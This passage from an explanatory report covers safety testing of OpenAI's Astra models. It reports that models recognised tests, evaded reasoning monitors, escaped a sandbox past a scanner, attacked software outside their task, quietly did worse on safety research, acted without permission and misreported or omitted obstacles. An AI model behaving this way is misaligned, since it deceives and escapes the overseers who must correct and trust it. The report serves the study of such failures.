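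GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone do not prove this, but if the newer model recognises more tests, equal scores are weak evidence that the two models would behave equally well in use.

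AISI concluded from its work on Astra that records of past incidents are valuable for designing tests, but that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown remains an open problem. The table lists the main flaws in these models. "Rule only" means the behaviour already broke OpenAI's rules or instructions, but no release test could detect it.

| Flaw | Layer that found it | Stage | Did a criterion already exist? |
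|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model escapes its sandbox and evades a scanner | Monitored use by employees | Limited internal use, after the standard tests | Rule only; the tests were designed for shorter tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra attacks software outside its task | AISI's simulated test | Before release; OpenAI released the model with safeguards | Yes, but Astra passed OpenAI's own honeypot test |
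| GPT-6 Astra quietly does worse work on safety research | Employees using the model | Internal use, two weeks before release | Rule only; OpenAI built a test afterwards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra acts without permission | Internal tests | Before release; OpenAI cancelled it | Yes, since GPT-5.6 at the latest |
| GPT-6.1 Astra misreports its actions | Internal tests | Before release; OpenAI cancelled it | Yes, since GPT-6 Astra at the latest |
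| GPT-6.2 Astra omits known obstacles from reports | Fixed tests | Before release; OpenAI released it | Yes |
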